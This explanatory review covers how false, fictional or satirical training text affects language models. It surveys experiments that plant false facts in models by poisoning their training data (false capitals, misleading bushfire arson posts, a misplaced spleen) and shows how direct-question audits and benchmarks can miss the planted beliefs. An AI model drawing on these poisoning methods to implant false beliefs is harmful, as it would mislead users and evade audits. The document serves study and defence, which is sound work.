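Novels, satirical articles, court reports and fact-checks contain false sentences that their authors do not assert, unlike the synthetic documents about cakes and gravity, which presented false claims as fact. Readers can tell from the framing, such as the word "novel" on a cover, the name of a satirical website, the words "he claimed that" or a verdict of "false" at the end of a fact-check. To learn correctly from such text, a model has to learn the framing along with the sentence. GPT-3 seems to have missed the fictional framing when it answered that all artificial intelligences follow Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics.

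### When training rewards attention to the frame

The sentences in a work of fiction often don't show that it is fiction. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026), a study of novels as training data, draws on literary theorists to explain how fiction works. Catherine Gallagher points out that a character's name looks like a reference to a particular person, although no such person exists. According to James Phelan, readers follow characters as if they were real while remaining aware that somebody invented them for a purpose. A page from the middle of a realist novel may contain nothing to indicate that its characters are invented. Developers also cut long texts into pieces for training, so a model may process a chapter without the book's cover.

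The journalist Alex Reisner found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction (cited in Roland and So).

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 pages of fiction in which robots obey the Three Laws and 1,000 factual pages stating that real robots do not. A model that ignores whether a page is fiction can do no better than give each version a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of ln 2, or 0.69, per page. A model that distinguishes fiction from fact can predict the right version almost every time, with a loss near zero, so training favours learning the distinction. Ignoring it adds only 0.06 to the average loss per page if the corpus has ten factual pages, and nothing if it has none.

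On this reasoning, a model should learn the frame best when plenty of other text states the truth plainly. Such text is likely to exist for a famous novel or myth, but much less likely for a made-up detail in an obscure one.

### Documents that announce their own falsity

Slocum and colleagues tried putting an explicit notice at the top of every synthetic document. One version stated that somebody had inserted the document into training data to make models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the false story and identified its untrue parts. Another described the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

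The notices weakened the model's belief in egregious falsehoods, such as an inverse-cube law of gravity, but had little or no effect on its belief in more plausible ones. Yet when the researchers asked the model whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily identified the disclaimer and recognised the documents as false. A model's ability to recognise a frame when asked evidently doesn't guarantee that the frame will affect what it learns.

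The researchers also trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post that explains synthetic document finetuning before training it on the synthetic documents themselves. The added training made no difference to how effectively the documents instilled the false facts.

These results do not show that fact-checks teach the myths they reject. In each synthetic document, the notice was followed by about 500 tokens supporting the false claim, whereas most of a debunking article argues against the claim. Hardly any of the ordinary web pages mixed in with the documents would have discussed the same subject. As in the robot example with no factual pages, little in the training data would have led the model to restrict the claim to documents with a disclaimer.

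### An instruction to pretend

Slocum and colleagues also trained models on synthetic conversations between a user and an assistant. Saying in the user's question or the assistant's answer that the content was false again weakened belief only in egregious falsehoods. The researchers weakened belief far more by placing a hidden instruction before each conversation, in which they set out the false story, said it was false and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the instruction after training and questioned the model as usual, it no longer believed the false facts, however plausible they were.

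The same kind of instruction had less effect when placed at the top of documents. It fully prevented belief in egregious falsehoods, but for the other grades of falsehood it mainly lowered belief on a test in which the model sees the complete true and false accounts and says which is more likely.

The researchers suspect that the instruction made the model attribute the claims to a role it was playing, so that training changed the role but not the model's ordinary answers. A simpler explanation is that the instruction already made the false answers likely, which left little for training to change. Each training step changes a token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that token. If a model normally gives a false answer a probability of 0.05, but 0.95 when told to pretend, the instruction reduces 1 − p at the first step from 0.95 to 0.05.

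The result for the longer disclaimer counts against this. That disclaimer also summarised the false story in advance, which should have made the rest of the document easier to predict, but it did not prevent belief. Perhaps the instruction worked best in conversations because post-training had taught the model to follow instructions there. If so, the method would be of little use in pretraining, before the model has learned to follow instructions.

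### Satire and quotation

None of these experiments trained models on satire or quotation, so it is unclear how far the results apply to either. Satire resembles the documents with disclaimers in some ways. A satirical article maintains its false story throughout, and the only explicit sign that it is satire may be the site's name, which a crawler can easily strip out with the menus. These similarities are a reason for concern about plausible satirical claims that nobody has refuted.

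Quotation usually keeps the frame next to the claim, as in "the senator claimed that the bridge was safe". Being close to the words the model is predicting could make the frame easier to learn. The disclaimer results do not settle this, because they come from notices at the top of a document, which are too different from attributions inside a sentence. A direct test would be to put the same invented claims into satire, quotation, fiction and fact-checks, train a separate model on each, and compare the models with a matched control.

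### Hogwarts and orrenite

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* also measures reality drift, the tendency to treat unrelated fictional things as real, with a test taken from Nutter and colleagues. The researchers ask whether something is real or fictional and begin the model's answer with "It is". They then compare the probabilities of the two possible next words:

p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

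The test averages p over three wordings of the question and three system prompts. It uses 24 fictional items from well-known stories, such as Hogwarts and the planet Tatooine, and 24 names made up for the test, such as the mineral orrenite and the Ondari River. It pairs each item with a real one of the same type, such as Hogwarts with Eton College and orrenite with olivine.

The table shows the average probability of "real", in per cent, for three kinds of model, all based on Qwen3-8B. The middle row averages 25 models, each trained on 10,000 documents about a single false fact. The model in the last row was trained on documents about many facts, with each document preceded by a tag stating the fact.

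| Model | Well-known fiction | Made-up names | Real counterparts of the made-up names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.2 | 0.8 | 94.6 |
| Trained on one false fact | 6.3 | 34.3 | 96.3 |
| Trained on many facts with tags | 0.9 | 11.6 | 95.8 |

Training on a single false fact made the models much more likely to accept unfamiliar names as real. It only slightly affected their answers about famous fiction and hardly affected those about real things. The original model had presumably read many pages that describe Hogwarts as fictional, but there are no pages about orrenite to correct the impression that it is a mineral. Synthetic documents also tend to include invented experts and institutes, which may teach a model that unfamiliar names in confidently written text refer to real things.

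The size of the effect varies between experiments. Nutter and colleagues found a probability of 55 per cent for Harry Potter, after a different kind of training on a larger Qwen model, which is far above the 6.3 per cent average for well-known fiction here. The averages are also somewhat uncertain because each set has only 24 pairs. The 95 per cent intervals for the gap between real and made-up things overlap for the original and tagged models, but not for the original and single-fact models.

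The model trained with tags saw far more false documents than any of the single-fact models, yet it was less affected. The test questions contained no tag, so the tag apparently served as a frame that kept much of the effect out of ordinary answers. But when the researchers trained on tagged documents alone, the training strongly affected answers to questions without a tag. They then added ordinary instructions with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact inside the tag, all paired with the original model's own answers. These examples serve the same purpose as the factual pages about robots, since they train the model to treat text differently when the frame is absent.

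### Familiar fiction beside invented nonsense

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) studied how 21 open models treat fictional statements. They collected statements about fictional things the models had probably seen in training, for example that the city of Bikini Bottom, from a children's cartoon, is in the Pacific Ocean. For comparison, they generated statements about names that should have been new to the models, for example that the city of Norminsk is in Jamoates. They classed both kinds as neither true nor false.

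The researchers asked the models about true statements, then asked again after placing 100 fictional or invented statements at the start of the prompt. They counted how often a model stopped calling a true statement true. For statements about the locations of cities, the median model did this 27 per cent of the time after fictional statements and 51 or 53 per cent of the time after invented ones, depending on how the researchers had made up the names. For definitions of words, the figures were 34 per cent after fictional statements and 49 or 67 per cent after invented ones. The difference was smaller for statements about medical treatments.

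Familiar fiction disturbed the models' factual answers less than nonsense did, but it still disturbed many. Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity, which fits the contrast between Hogwarts and orrenite, but they acknowledge that they cannot separate familiarity from everything related to it. A list of a hundred meaningless names may also lead a model to expect more of the same and choose "neither". This is more likely because the models had to choose among three fixed answers.

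Dies and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations. They trained a probe to pick out true statements, then retrained it with the fictional or invented statements also labelled as true. The median share of true statements that the probe no longer classified as true stayed below 2, 4 or 8 per cent, depending on the subject. This shows that a probe can learn to classify fiction as true and still classify most true statements correctly. It does not show that the models distinguish fiction from fact, because the true statements kept their label in both rounds of training.

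Slocum and colleagues examined the components of the stricter probe they had used on planted facts. Some components responded to hypothetical scenarios, which shifted the probe towards classifying a statement as false. This is a small clue that the model may represent some planted facts partly as it represents suppositions.

### BERT with and without novels

All 21 models that Dies and colleagues tested were already trained, presumably on text that included fiction. To find out what fiction contributes, Roland and So trained two versions of BERT, a Google model from 2018 that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. One version learned from 2 billion words of Wikipedia, and the other from 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels from the self-publishing site Smashwords. Roland and So then measured how often each version guessed the hidden word in texts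 they had held back from training.

| Training text | Correct on Wikipedia | Correct on novels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia only | 65% | 54% |
| Wikipedia and novels | 63% | 66% |

When novels replaced a quarter of the training text, the model's score fell two percentage points on Wikipedia and rose twelve on novels. The fiction may not have caused the small drop, because this version was also trained on a quarter less Wikipedia text.

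Even on Wikipedia text, the version trained on novels was better at predicting a couple of dozen words, including "you", "she", "know", "want", "could" and "would". It did particularly badly on some first names, including Michelle and Ronnie. Roland and So conclude that training on novels taught the model to keep track of people through a text and to represent what they think and say.

Each version also generated 50 sentences. The version trained only on Wikipedia produced sentences about elections, bird nests and hit singles. About half of the other version's sentences included dialogue, and another quarter described characters' thoughts or actions, although novels made up only a quarter of its training text. The generation method favours common words, which may partly explain this.

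The study does not measure whether either version is more truthful, but one sampled sentence from the Wikipedia-only version gives exact dates in 1902 for elections to the Lok Sabha in British India. The Lok Sabha, the lower house of the Indian parliament, did not exist until half a century later. Removing fiction therefore does not stop a model from making things up. It may even make the inventions harder to notice, since a false sentence in the style of an encyclopaedia is easier to mistake for fact than a line of dialogue from a romance.

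BERT is also not a good guide to how a modern chatbot treats fiction, because it is small, it fills in gaps instead of continuing text, and neither version had any post-training. To test whether novels lead larger models to assert more fictional claims, researchers would need to train a similar pair of larger models and then ask them factual questions about the things the novels describe.

### False claims paired with corrections

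Debunking text has an advantage over fiction and satire because it states the truth along with the falsehood. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) propose using this for what they call model immunization. They fine-tune an existing model on a small number of false claims, each labelled as false and paired with a correction, mixed with a larger amount of truthful text.

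They argue that misinformation has characteristic patterns, such as the phrase "some experts believe", references to nonexistent studies and questions that assume a false premise. Deleting particular false claims from the training data would leave these patterns in place, so they want to teach the model to reject the patterns. Joshi and colleagues similarly hold that unreliable sources share features that a model can learn.

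Raza and colleagues took 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science from fact-checkers and existing datasets. They mixed these with 30,609 questions and answers from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages, so that false claims made up 5 per cent of the examples. After fine-tuning on this mixture, four open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters averaged 52.5 per cent on TruthfulQA, up from 40.1 per cent. They also rejected 76.0 per cent of 200 false claims absent from the training data, up from 45.8 per cent. Their average score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by only half a point.

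The researchers then varied the share of false claims for one of the models, Mistral-7B.

| Share of false claims in the fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA | False claims rejected | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 42.3% | 47.5% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 47.8% | 64.5% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 55.8% | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 57.2% | 83.5% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 56.8% | 85.0% | 55.2% |

The model in the top row was not fine-tuned, so the comparison does not show what fine-tuning on the truthful questions alone would have achieved. The rise between 2 and 5 per cent is better evidence that the false claims and their corrections mattered, because both of those models were fine-tuned.

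A more serious problem is that the researchers report how often the models rejected false claims, but not how often they rejected true ones. A model that rejected every claim would score 100 per cent on this test. This is a real risk because every claim the models were trained to judge was false. If an immunised model rejected 76 per cent of false claims and 50 per cent of true ones, it would judge only 63 per cent of an equal mix correctly. The gain on TruthfulQA suggests that the models learned more than a general tendency to reject claims, but many TruthfulQA questions invite a popular misconception, so that tendency would help there too. Raza and colleagues warn that a model trained this way might refuse to discuss vaccines even for legitimate educational purposes.

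Some of the gain could also come from overlap, since fact-checkers and the designers of TruthfulQA both collect well-known myths. To test whether immunisation extends beyond the subjects it covers, the researchers trained a model on false health claims alone. It rejected 84.2 per cent of new false claims about health, 68.5 per cent about science and 61.8 per cent about politics. This suggests that some of the effect carries over to other subjects, but it is hard to tell how much without the model's scores for each subject before training.

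Raza and colleagues argue that immunisation would become poisoning without labels. Slocum and colleagues found that labels alone do little to protect a model against plausible falsehoods. The two positions are compatible because the training text differed in what followed the label. In Slocum and colleagues' synthetic documents, the label came before several hundred tokens supporting the claim, and the model learned to produce those tokens. In immunisation, a correction follows the claim, and the model is meant to learn to produce the correction.

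Pretraining on a fact-check falls between the two, because the model learns to produce both the myth and the correction. Pages that reject a link between vaccines and autism still put the two words close together, so a model might learn the association from them, as GPT-J may have done with Bell Labs and Google. The gains from immunisation are therefore not evidence that adding fact-checks to a pretraining corpus would work equally well.

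## False bushfire posts and the decisions built on them

In January 2020, during Australia's bushfires, police in New South Wales announced they had taken legal action against 183 people since 8 November. According to the Narrabri Courier's *Many bushfire related arrests* (2020), a near-verbatim reprint of the announcement, the action ranged from cautions to criminal charges. Police had charged 24 people over fires they had allegedly lit deliberately. Another 53 had allegedly ignored a total fire ban, and 47 had allegedly dropped a lighted cigarette or match.

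The next day, the newspaper The Australian ran the headline "Firebugs fuelling crisis as arson arrest toll hits 183" over an article that combined figures from five states. The Australian Press Council later accepted that the article may have led readers to overestimate the number of arsonists, but found no breach of its standards. A Facebook post claimed that "183 arsonists were arrested in one province: New South Wales". AAP FactCheck's *Are arson figures on social media a bushfire beat-up?* (2021) rated a similar post false, since police had charged only 24 of the 183 people, or 13 per cent, over deliberately lit fires. About 300 Twitter accounts pushed the arson story before genuine users took it up, according to The Conversation's *Bushfires, bots and arson claims*.

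In *Misinformation without triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a language model on such Facebook posts. Many studies of false training text, including Churina and colleagues', mainly test whether a model prefers the false answer when asked about the fact directly. Tian and Rizoiu wanted to know whether that answer predicts what the model does when a summary or a decision depends on the fact.

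### One hundred passages about arson arrests

The researchers continued training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 256,000 tokens of text. In one version of the text, 100 short passages with the misleading claim made up 1.76 per cent of the tokens. A second version had corrected posts in the same positions, and a third had neutral background text. They trained on each version from three random starting points. All three versions also included accurate passages that gave 183 as the number of people facing legal action, so a model could learn the number without seeing the misleading posts.

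The researchers then gave each model 12 prompts asking for summaries, interpretations, opinions or public briefings about the fires. None of the prompts contained the false claim, and ten did not mention arson. In 15 of 36 answers, models trained on the misleading posts asserted that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 of 36 for models trained on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 for models trained on neutral text. Thirteen of those 15 answers came from prompts that did not mention arson.

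The 36 answers in each group come from only three models. The models trained on the misleading posts made the claim 2, 5 and 8 times out of 12, and no model in the other two groups made it more than once. If the posts had no effect, all three models trained on them would still rank above all three trained on corrected posts one time in twenty by chance. The result is reasonable evidence of an effect but gives only a rough idea of its size.

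The dose is also hard to compare with ordinary pretraining. As a share of tokens, it is over a thousand times the lowest rate in the vaccine experiment, but the passages totaled only 4,500 tokens. As in other experiments on existing models, the false text came at the end of training.

Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13, as in "13 people were arrested for arson". Tian and Rizoiu conclude that a model can retain a misleading story without its number, so an auditor who searched for "183" would miss more than half of these answers. That is true, but an answer that gives 13 arrests hardly exaggerates the role of arson, since police had charged 24 people. The models were also bad at numbers in general. After training on the corrected posts, 18 of 36 answers gave the wrong number of people charged, about as many as after training on the misleading posts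 (17).

### Separating the number from the wording

The researchers wrote new passages that varied the number and the legal wording separately, to find out which part of the posts caused models to learn the arson story. They trained three models on each combination and asked each model four questions.

| Number in the passages | Wording in the passages | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
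| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | Alleged charges | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 | Arrests for arson | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 183 | Alleged charges | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 183 | Arrests for arson | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The models learned about arson arrests from the wording, and the number that came with it had little effect on whether they made the claim. Results were similar on the 12 prompts from the first experiment, where 14 and 16 of 36 answers asserted arrests after the arrest wording and none did after the other wording.

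The passages in the second row are less clearly false than the original posts. The Australian's article itself reported that police had arrested 24 people in New South Wales for deliberately lighting fires. "Arrested for arson" leaves out that the offences were only alleged, but it is close to the truth when the number given is 24. The claim is seriously false only when it combines the arson wording with the large number. In the first experiment, only seven of the 36 answers combined arson arrests with 183.

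Tian and Rizoiu also tested decisions that depend only on the number. They asked the models from the first experiment how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires, then checked whether each reply exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. The true figure, 24, exceeds neither. About a quarter of the way through training on the misleading posts, 22 of 48 replies gave 183. By the end of training, only three did, but wrong decisions had risen from 78 to 86 out of 96, because 133, which also exceeds both thresholds, had replaced 183 in most of the replies.

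The misleading posts do not explain all of these errors. Models trained on neutral text also drifted towards 133 and ended with 68 wrong decisions out of 96, compared with 48 for those trained on corrected posts. The misleading posts added 18 errors relative to neutral text. None of the models gave the correct figure of 24 at the end.

### A guessing game with eight cards

In a more controlled test, the researchers trained models on false statements about capital cities, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". A matched control received true statements in the same positions. The researchers then used the models in a game called Guess the Capital, which did not appear in the training text.

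Each round uses a board of eight cards, each naming a city: the country's true capital, the planted capital, and the capitals of six other countries. A computer program gives the model seven yes-or-no questions, each of which names four cards and asks whether the capital is among them. The model's input is only the question, not the full board. The program then picks the card whose correct answers would most closely match the model's seven answers.

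The table shows possible patterns for three of the cards when the question is about France.

| Card | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Berlin | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Rome | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |

Any two patterns differ in exactly four answers, so the program still picks the right card if the model gets one answer wrong. Paris and Berlin differ on questions 1, 2, 5 and 6. For Berlin to beat Paris, the model's answers must match Berlin's on at least three of these questions, or on two if a tie-break favors Berlin.

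If a model's answers fit Paris on some questions and Berlin on others, the program can pick a third city. Suppose the answers match Paris on questions 1 and 5 and Berlin on 2 and 6, and the model also gets question 3 wrong. Its answers then differ from Rome's pattern in one place and from the Paris and Berlin patterns in three places each, so the program picks Rome.

The model does not write its answers. For each group of four cards, the researchers compute

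ℓ = ln P("true") − ln P("false")

and count the answer as yes if ℓ is at least as high for the four named cards as for the other four. Comparing the two groups cancels out any general tendency to favour "true" or "false". Because the program's rule never changes, a different choice on the same board can only come from different answers by the model.

### Planted capitals in direct questions and in the game

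The table shows the results in per cent, averaged over five training runs for each model. The first results column shows how often the model, when asked directly, rated the planted capital as more probable than the true one. "True" and "false" refer to the statements used in training.

| Model | Planted capital preferred, direct (false) | Planted card chosen (true) | Planted card chosen (false) | Correct card chosen (true) | Correct card chosen (false) |
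| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 56.5 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 88.7 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 91.4 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 84.7 | 79.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 95.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 | 13.4 | 88.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 99.4 | 96.1 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 84.2 | 78.9 |

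On direct questions, the models preferred the planted capital 95.8 to 100 per cent of the time. In the game, training on false information made the program choose it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often. Tian and Rizoiu call this difference an audit gap.

Part of the gap arises because the direct test turns a slight preference into a definite answer. For the two smallest models, the training text kept 465 true statements about each country alongside the 1,000 false ones, so 68 per cent of the statements were false. In similar training runs, the planted capital's average share of the probability for the two cities was 61 per cent in the smallest model and 57 per cent in the next. A direct test that records only which city is more probable scores such a preference as 100 per cent. With 500 false statements, the numbers of true and false statements were nearly equal, and these models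 preferred the planted capital in 54.5 per cent of cases.

The game's questions reduce the effect further. On a question that separates the true capital from the planted one, the smallest model sided with the planted capital 42 per cent of the time, compared with 27 to 29 per cent for models trained on true statements. The program's error correction then removes many of the remaining effects. If the model sides with the planted capital on each separating question with an independent probability r, the chance that it does so on at least three of the four is

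4r³(1 − r) + r⁴

For r = 0.42 the formula gives about 20 per cent, close to the observed 21.3. The match is partly luck, because the formula ignores ties and third cards, and for the next model it gives 3 per cent when the observed rate was 5.6. But it shows that a rule combining seven answers can hide much of a model's error, which doesn't happen when a decision depends on a single answer.

Gemma-2-9B's accuracy in the game also fell by 26.4 points, of which the planted card accounts for only 10.3. Some of the other errors may come from mixed answers, as in the example with Rome. But in a separate run, Gemma also got worse at questions where the true and planted capitals were in the same group, which suggests that training on the planted capitals damaged its general ability to answer this kind of question.

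### Stating a fact without using it

To answer one of the game's questions, a model has to recall the capital and then check whether it is in a list. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) reports that models recall stored facts well but struggle with simple classifications of them, such as whether a number is even or odd, unless they write out their reasoning. That difficulty cannot fully explain the results here. After training on true statements, seven of the eight models led the program to the right card at least 84 per cent of the time, so they could do both steps with capitals they had learned in pretraining.

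*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) suggests that new facts might be harder for models to use than facts from their earlier training. Shi fine-tuned models on changed facts, such as a person's new nationality, then asked questions that needed a second step, such as who is head of state of that person's country. The models could restate the new fact 97 to 100 per cent of the time but correctly answered only about 30 per cent of the two-step questions. The original models correctly answered 51 to 54 per cent of similar questions about facts from their earlier training.

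Shi's explanation is that the network starts looking up the country for the second step in its middle layers, but fine-tuning changes the answer mainly near the output. When Shi inserted the model's own representation of the new country into a middle layer of a Qwen model, accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the test rose from 21–28 per cent to about 55 per cent. Churina and colleagues also found that planted answers took over mostly in the late layers. Nobody has tested this explanation on the capitals game.

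Models may use a planted false fact more often if they have to state it first. Tian and Rizoiu asked three Qwen models trained on false capitals to name the currency or continent of a country's capital. When the models answered immediately, they gave the planted city's currency or continent on one of 231 questions. When they had to name the capital first, they did so on 63. One model correctly gave Chile's currency as the peso, but when asked to name the capital first, it answered Berlin and then the euro. A model can give Chile's currency without using its capital, so the immediate answers don't prove that it ignored the false fact. Still, assistants that write out their reasoning may act on planted facts more often than the game suggests.

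The lack of variety in the training text may also have limited the effect. The smaller Qwen models were trained on the false capitals in only five sentence patterns, and in experiments by Slocum and colleagues, low variety also limited the use of false facts.

### Correct answers that hide a change

A model can also answer a direct question correctly even though false training has changed its decisions. After training on 500 false statements per country, the smallest Qwen model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases (11 countries in each of three runs). Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the choice changed from the true card to the planted one. In the same cases, two models trained on true statements from different starting points disagreed in this way on only about three boards.

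The direct test missed the effect because it recorded only which capital scored higher. For the facts that passed, the difference in log probability per token between the planted capital and the true one had risen from −18.4 to −0.15. On that scale, the planted capital's share of the two cities' combined probability rose from about one in a hundred million to 46 per cent. An evaluator who looked at the scores would have noticed the change. But the scores did not reliably predict which countries would cause errors in the game. Across training runs, the correlation between scores and errors ranged from −0.63 to 0.77, with each correlation based on only 11 countries.

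Models that nobody has deliberately poisoned can also answer correctly when asked directly but fail in a task. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, gave eight models 300 false claims, first alone and then inside ordinary work requests. GPT-5.1 corrected 96 per cent of the claims presented alone, but only 10 per cent of those inside a request. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 99 and 68 per cent. The requests discouraged unsolicited comments, which probably contributed to the drop. The false claims were in the prompts, so the result is not evidence about training text, but it is another reason to test models on realistic tasks.

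General benchmarks are even less likely to reveal a planted fact, as in the medical study. Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen3.5-9B to place the spleen on the wrong side of the body, and it gave the false answer to all 12 of their questions about the spleen's position. On the 14,042 questions of MMLU, it scored only 0.2 points below a model trained on accurate text about the spleen. Only six of those questions mention the spleen. Two of the six ask about its location, and the model answered both correctly. Both models scored about 8 points below the original, so anyone who compared the falsely trained model only with the original would have blamed the false text for a drop caused by continued training.

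### Retraining on the true capitals

Tian and Rizoiu tried two ways of repairing the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the first, they continued training it on text that did not mention the affected countries. The false answers remained, and the model began its answer with the planted city on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121.

The second was to train the model on the correct capitals. In one experiment, all the true statements about 11 countries had been replaced with false ones in the earlier training. After retraining, the models preferred the true capital 96 to 100 per cent of the time when asked directly. But the program then chose the correct card in only 10.8 per cent of games, slightly less than the 12.5 per cent expected by chance. Models that had never seen the false statements chose correctly 88.4 per cent of the time after the same retraining.

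The researchers describe this as a failure to restore the decisions. But the program had chosen the correct card in 81 to 94 per cent of games before the retraining, even though the false statements had already changed the direct answers. The retraining therefore seems to have broken the models' ability to play.

The models' answers support this reading. They answered "true" about half the time, whether or not that was correct, and the program chose the planted card on only 25 of 825 boards. If the models had still been acting on the false capitals, the program should have chosen the planted card far more often.

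It is unclear why retraining did so much more damage to models previously trained on false statements. Perhaps the other models already knew the capitals, so the same text changed their weights much less. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on new facts can quickly disrupt recall of old ones, perhaps by disturbing how the network retrieves them. But the first change of capitals had not ruined the game, so the size of the change cannot be the only cause. A useful control would change 11 facts twice without using any false statements, for example with the codes of an invented filing system.

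The result may also depend on the model and the type of fact. The researchers planned nine combinations of model and fact type, but six failed a basic competence test for the game before the false training began. Of the remaining three, only the Qwen model with capitals had controls that kept playing well throughout the retraining.

In a second experiment, the earlier training had included true statements alongside the false ones, as real web text usually does. Retraining brought direct answers back to 98.8 per cent correct, while game accuracy fell from 88.8 to 82.7 per cent. Game accuracy was higher than the controls in some runs and lower in others, so there is no good evidence that the false training caused it lasting damage.

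The false capitals were still easier to bring back in the retrained models. When the researchers told these models to use the planted capital, the program chose it on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for models never trained on falsehoods.

Putting the correct information in the prompt worked better in two small tests. One retrained model went from 43 to 55 correct choices out of 55 when the prompt stated the true capital. In the bushfire study, explaining the legal categories in the prompt removed the claim about arson arrests from all 12 answers, although three still gave a wrong number of people charged.

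## Finding false content in a web-scale corpus

Retraining a model on the correct capitals helps only if somebody knows which ones it gets wrong. To avoid training on false text in the first place, a developer has to find it in the corpus, where nothing marks it as false. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) count 3.2 billion documents in OLMo 2's training data. Reading one a minute without stopping would take a person about 6,000 years. Developers therefore have to rely on programs, and the ones that need the least compute don't process the text at all.

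### Lists of unreliable sites

A program can compare each page's domain with a list of sites known for misinformation. TildeOpen's developers excluded the Pravda network this way. The comparison takes almost no compute, but somebody has to keep the list up to date. In 2019 the founders of YourNewsWire, which many fact-checkers had identified as a source of misinformation, moved the site to newspunch.com. A list with only the old domain would have missed everything they published afterwards.

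Carragher, Williams and Carley (2024), in *Detection and Discovery of Misinformation Sources using Attributed Webgraphs*, checked how many sites on older lists still existed. Only 35 to 44 per cent of the sites were still live on three of four unmaintained lists from 2017 to 2019, compared with 96 per cent on Media Bias/Fact Check, which is regularly updated. An old list can still catch a dead site's pages in training data, because web archives keep them under the old address. But it misses the site's successors, and it may wrongly exclude good pages if someone else takes over the address.

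Lists also cover very little of the web. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses one of the largest sets of expert ratings, which covers 11,520 news sites. Its map of the web for December 2024 has 45 million domains, or about 3,900 for every rated site. Keeping only popular sites would still leave some misinformation sites, since *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) counts 15 among the 10,000 most popular.

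### Predicting a site's rating from its links

Unreliable sites tend to link to one another, so links can help classify sites that nobody has rated. For each site, Carragher and colleagues collected 24 attributes that marketers use to improve search rankings, such as the number of links from universities. Using these attributes, a classifier that combined many small decision trees reached an F1 score of 0.96 on a set of 137 news sites. On a set of 3,211 sites, the same method scored 0.76. A graph neural network, which also uses information about the sites at the other end of each link, scored 0.82.

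The larger set leaves out sites with fewer than 10,000 incoming links. This cutoff removed most of the dead sites but also more than 500 live ones. We can therefore learn little from the scores about small personal blogs, where Jia and colleagues found many of the false medical claims in their study.

Carragher and colleagues also used links to search for unlisted sites. They found 270 sites that linked heavily to known unreliable ones, then followed the other links from those 270 sites. Automatic filtering left about 2,000 candidates. Of the 200 they checked by hand, 47 per cent frequently published misinformation and 42 per cent were not news sites. Most of the sites they found were American and on the far right, like those on the starting list. Such a search probably misses misinformation from countries and movements that the starting list covers poorly.

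Kondrup and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, building monthly maps of 45 to 51 million domains from Common Crawl. They trained models to predict a site's expert rating, from 0 to 1. The table shows the models' average error for December 2024.

| Information used | Average error |
| --- | --- |
| None (every site gets the average rating) | 0.167 |
| Domain name, given to GPT-5-mini | 0.162 |
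| Links | 0.128 |
| Text | 0.118 |
| Links and text | 0.111 |
| Links and text over three months | 0.107 |

Compared with guessing the average, the best model reduced the error by just over a third, while GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, barely reduced it. Without web search, GPT-5-mini declined to rate about a fifth of the sites.

In a second task, the researchers classified sites as credible or not with 85 per cent accuracy. This result mostly reflects how well they detected phishing, in which sites imitate others to steal passwords. About 650,000 of the labelled domains came from collections for studying phishing, and only 4,818 came from lists of misinformation. A model trained on the misinformation labels alone correctly classified 47.1 per cent of the full test set, less than the 53 per cent it would have got by giving every site the same answer.

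Links also change quickly. Only 19 per cent of the links in the maps for October to December 2024 appeared in all three months. A model that used only October's links was 73.0 per cent accurate for October but 47.5 per cent accurate for November. Adding text nearly eliminated this drop, with accuracies of 81.4 per cent for October and 81.2 per cent for November.

### Why a site's rating does not settle a page's truth

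*Reliability Criteria for News Websites* (Heuer and Glassman, 2024) lists the nine criteria that NewsGuard uses to rate sites. One is whether the site repeatedly publishes false content. Others include whether it corrects errors, discloses its owners, labels advertising and names its writers. These practices probably make false articles rarer, but a site can follow all of them and still publish one. Heuer and Glassman's main argument for rating whole sites is that there are far fewer sites than articles.

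Suppose ten unreliable sites have 10,000 pages each, and 30 per cent of those pages are false. Suppose also that a thousand reputable sites of the same size have 1 per cent false pages. Blocking the ten unreliable sites removes 30,000 false pages along with 70,000 accurate ones, but leaves the 100,000 false pages on the reputable sites, more than three quarters of the original 130,000.

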